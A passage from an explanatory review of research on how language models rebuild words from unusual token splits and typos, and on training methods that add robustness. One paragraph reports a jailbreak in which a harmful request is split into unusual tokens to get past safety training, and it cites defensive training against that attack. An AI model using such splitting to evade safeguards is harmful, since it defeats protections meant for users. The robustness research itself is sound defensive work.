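All three models rebuilt many of the tokens, but the score doesn't reliably predict which model will lose the least accuracy. Qwen had the lowest score and lost the least. It may rebuild some words in a form that doesn't resemble their embeddings, which this method would miss. Timing seems to matter for Llama, where only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers and most of the rest appeared much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy.

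#### Removing the recovered words

A recovered word could be a by-product that the model never uses. Yang and colleagues tested this by erasing it. For each word, they took the hidden states at the positions of its letters and subtracted the part that pointed in the word's direction:

h ← h − (h · w)w

Here h is the hidden state and w is the vector the model uses to output the word. If w is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then h · w is 3, and the subtraction leaves (0, 4). The rest of the hidden state does not change.

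Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers erased the rebuilt words from the early layers through to the end of the network, but hardly changed when they started in the later layers. Even in Llama, where only a small share of words was recovered early, erasing those words lowered accuracy a lot. This is good evidence that the models use the rebuilt words, and do so early. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because starting earlier also means making more changes in total.

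To rebuild a word, a model has to combine information from its letters. It does this through attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on others. When the researchers blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers, all three models recovered fewer words. Blocking it from an early layer onward lowered accuracy much more than blocking it only in later layers. Longer words were harder to rebuild. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

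These experiments kept the spelling intact, so every letter the model needed was present and in order, unlike in a word with a typo.

### What pretraining changes

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through pretraining. They gave it programming problems in which each token had a 50% chance of being split, and measured

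x = h(retokenized) − h(usual)

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They averaged this difference over many retokenized versions of each prompt and took the length of the result. If the model treated all segmentations alike, the length would be zero.

The difference shrank during pretraining in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Prompts with typos followed the same pattern.

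This is compatible with the nonsense that base models write, even though they have had all of this pretraining. The last layer determines which token the model writes next, so a base model can process the two versions of a prompt in much the same way through most of its layers and still produce different text. That fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that base models recognise the words and then imitate the apparent bad spelling.

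The match isn't conclusive, because nobody has shown that the difference in the last layer represents bad spelling. Also, the last layer in this analysis differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step. The distances are raw, so some of the shrinking in earlier layers could reflect changes in vector length rather than greater similarity.

The model's answers improved on a similar schedule. Jain and colleagues found that it solved more problems from retokenized prompts as pretraining went on, and many more after supervised fine-tuning. Its results with the usual tokens improved at the same time, so handling unusual tokens looks like part of its general ability rather than a separate skill learned at one stage.

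### Why typos need more than joining

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested models on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The first test made every character a separate token. The second inserted a random invisible character after each visible one, which also breaks words into single characters but adds as much noise as there is text. This insertion method is meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot.

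| Model | Usual tokens | Every character separate | Invisible character after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% |

Both models read single characters almost as well as normal text, but they lost more than half of their accuracy when they also had to ignore extra characters. A result of 91% on retokenized text is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's accuracy when the text itself changes. Inserted characters are only one kind of edit, and the test used far more noise than ordinary typing produces.

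Segmentation still affects accuracy after the text has changed. When the researchers inserted a capital A after each character instead of an invisible one, Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, one A did less harm than two.

Retokenization can do more damage than typos. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Jain and colleagues found that OLMo 2 solved more problems from prompts with typos than from retokenized ones. But the typos changed one letter in each selected token and appeared only in the written description of the task, and the retokenized prompts contained more tokens. The comparison mostly shows that many unusual splits can be worse than a few light typos.

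### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues tried to separate a model's response to a typo from its response to an unusual split into tokens. They asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. They also split a correctly spelled version of each definition into the same number of tokens as the misspelled one.

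They then looked for individual neurons that were more active for typos than for either kind of clean text. The score of a neuron is

Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

where s is its average activity on each version. A neuron that responds to any split word has a high s(split), so it gets a low score. The researchers called the top 0.5% typo neurons.

Gemma 2 had many of these neurons in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in their late layers. All the models had a substantial number in the middle layers, which tend to combine information from the whole sentence. In Gemma 2, the neurons in the early middle layers were more active when the model answered correctly despite the typo, so they may help correct it.

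To see what the neurons do, the researchers switched them off and compared the result with switching off the same number at random.

| Gemma 2 model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | none | 100% | 86% |
| 2 billion | random | 98% | 87% |
| 2 billion | typo | 84% | 73% |
| 27 billion | none | 100% | 95% |
| 27 billion | random | 98% | 94% |
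| 27 billion | typo | 96% | 91% |

The typo neurons matter more than random ones, but they don't only handle typos. In the smaller model, switching them off lowered the score by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. They probably process word forms and grammar in general, which a typo makes harder. The method also doesn't distinguish neurons that help fix a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted.

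Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention across many tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, switching off these heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions to 75%, compared with 80% for random heads. In the 27-billion-parameter model, switching off random heads did much more harm, with accuracy at 33%, compared with 67% without the typo heads. Larger models don't seem to depend on a small set of heads to correct typos.

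### Rewriting the question before answering

A model that reasons in writing can also write out a corrected version of the text before it starts on the problem. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3's answers to the problems containing invisible characters by whether the model had done this. They used Qwen3 to help sort them.

| What Qwen3 wrote first | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
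| A clean version with mistakes | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that rewriting helps, because about half of the answers that included a clean version of the problem were correct, compared with a third of the others. Answers with a faulty rewrite were correct no more often than answers with no rewrite. However, the problems that Qwen could rewrite accurately may have been the ones it could already read.

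Better evidence comes from asking the models to rewrite the problems. When told to remove the meaningless characters first, Qwen did so almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. One worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 had rewritten only 5% of the problems unprompted. Its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example.

The researchers think that Qwen recovers the meaning inside the network before it writes anything, and they found attention heads in a related Qwen model that mostly ignored the inserted characters. Qwen doesn't seem to follow a rule such as skipping every second character. It wrote the clean version in whole words, and it made more mistakes on longer text, whereas a simple rule would work equally well at any length. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction hardly affected its accuracy on clean problems, but with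 the invisible characters in both parts, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%.

When the text was intact and only the tokens were unusual, the models answered without mentioning the problem or writing out a clean version.

### Training on varied segmentations

The models in these studies learned to handle unusual tokens without any training aimed at that skill. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains that skill directly by randomizing how the tokenizer splits words. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, removes each from the list with probability p, and applies the remaining merge it learned earliest. It stops when the list is empty. When p is 0, this is ordinary byte-pair encoding.

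The four merges that Sennrich and colleagues learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" normally turn "lower" into "low" and "er". The table shows one way dropout could change this split.

| Step | Possible merges | Removed by chance | Applied | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + end mark, l + o | none | r + end mark | l, o, w, e, r |
| 2 | l + o, e + r | l + o | e + r | l, o, w, er |
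| 3 | l + o | l + o | none | l, o, w, er |

With BPE-dropout at p = 0.1, "lower" keeps its usual tokens about 87% of the time. Otherwise, the model has to predict the surrounding text from smaller pieces, which gives it practice connecting those pieces with the word. The typo "lwoer" produces the same four pieces that "lower" can split into, but in a different order, which suggests why this training might help with misspellings. Chai and colleagues reported in 2024 that BPE-dropout can reduce the harm from typos. But the method doesn't change any letters, so it gives the model no direct practice in correcting wrong ones.

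#### Choosing the splits more evenly

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a newer method called StochasTok in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. It starts with the usual tokens, replaces a random one with two shorter vocabulary entries that together spell the same string, and repeats this a set number of times.

StochasTok can't produce every possible segmentation. Suppose the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but not "revol" or "volution". The split "re", "vol", "ution" is valid, but no series of two-way splits leads to it. The researchers therefore designed Uniform-K, which fixes the number of extra splits and gives every segmentation of the text with that many splits an equal chance of being chosen.

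A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in o. After ordinary training, it answered 94.0% correctly with the usual tokens and 64.2% with randomly chosen ones. Training with Uniform-K, with one extra split for every two tokens, raised these scores to 96.2% and 95.6%. StochasTok raised them to 94.8% and 94.3%. Neither method slows the finished model.

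The difference between the methods was clearer against an adversary. Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can get past a model's safety training by splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens without changing its text. Steger and colleagues used the same kind of attack to make their model answer incorrectly. The attack lowered accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after ordinary training, but only to 69.6% after training with Uniform-K. StochasTok gave less protection than Uniform-K with the same number of splits.

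Pretraining alone with varied tokens made a small model only slightly more robust, and fine-tuning it with varied tokens helped much more. Showing a model examples in its prompt had a smaller effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 70.3% of randomly split letter questions correctly when given ten solved examples in the usual tokens, and 81.8% when the examples used StochasTok's splits. Gains on general knowledge and reasoning questions were a few points at most.

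These accuracies are all for unchanged text, so they don't show how well the models would correct a typo.

#### Why more ordinary text isn't a substitute

Training on more text alone is unlikely to teach a model much about variation inside words. A standard tokenizer splits a correctly spelled word the same way every time, so another million copies of "revolution" add no new segmentations. Only misspellings and related forms, such as "dictionaries" for "dictionary", add new ones, and they make up a small share of the words in edited text.

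The available measurements fit this reasoning, although none tests it directly. In the study by Altıntaş and colleagues, the amount of training text had little effect on how well models withstood altered questions. Jain and colleagues found that further pretraining increased the effect of typos on OLMo 2's last layer.

### Training on noisy text

The most direct way to prepare a model for typos is to put typos in its training data. Pruthi and colleagues had little success with this in 2019 when they trained BERT on typos chosen to fool it, but Tao and colleagues got better results with random noise.

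Researchers continued training several language models on noisy text and measured how far noise shifted the models' next-token predictions. The training reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence caused by replacing 10% of characters from 0.30 to 0.17. It barely changed the divergence caused by deleting 10% of words, which was 0.17 before the training.

The researchers updated only the top layers of each network, the ones closest to the output. The word-recovery experiments suggest that models rebuild words mainly in the early layers, which this training didn't change. The improvement therefore probably came from the models making better use of imperfectly rebuilt words. Training the early layers too might help more, but the researchers didn't test this.

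Noisy training also improved accuracy on two classification tasks. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 13% on AG's News with 30% of characters replaced, and its accuracy on clean stories rose from 67% to 68%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 5% on film reviews with 10% of characters replaced, 6% with 20% replaced and 19% with 30% replaced, and it also lost no accuracy on clean text.

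Tao and colleagues also gave two copies of BERT contrastive training for sentence embeddings. For one copy, they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a misspelled version of it. When 10% of characters were replaced, this copy kept 59% of its score on clean text, compared with 52% for the other copy, though it did slightly worse on clean text. Training on misspelled pairs helped only against character noise. A mixture of misspellings, missing words and keyboard errors slowed the decline under character noise just as well and also kept the model robust to missing words.

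Noisy training made the language models differ more in how they respond to typos. The spread between them under character noise rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so a developer can't assume a gain measured on one model will be the same size on another.
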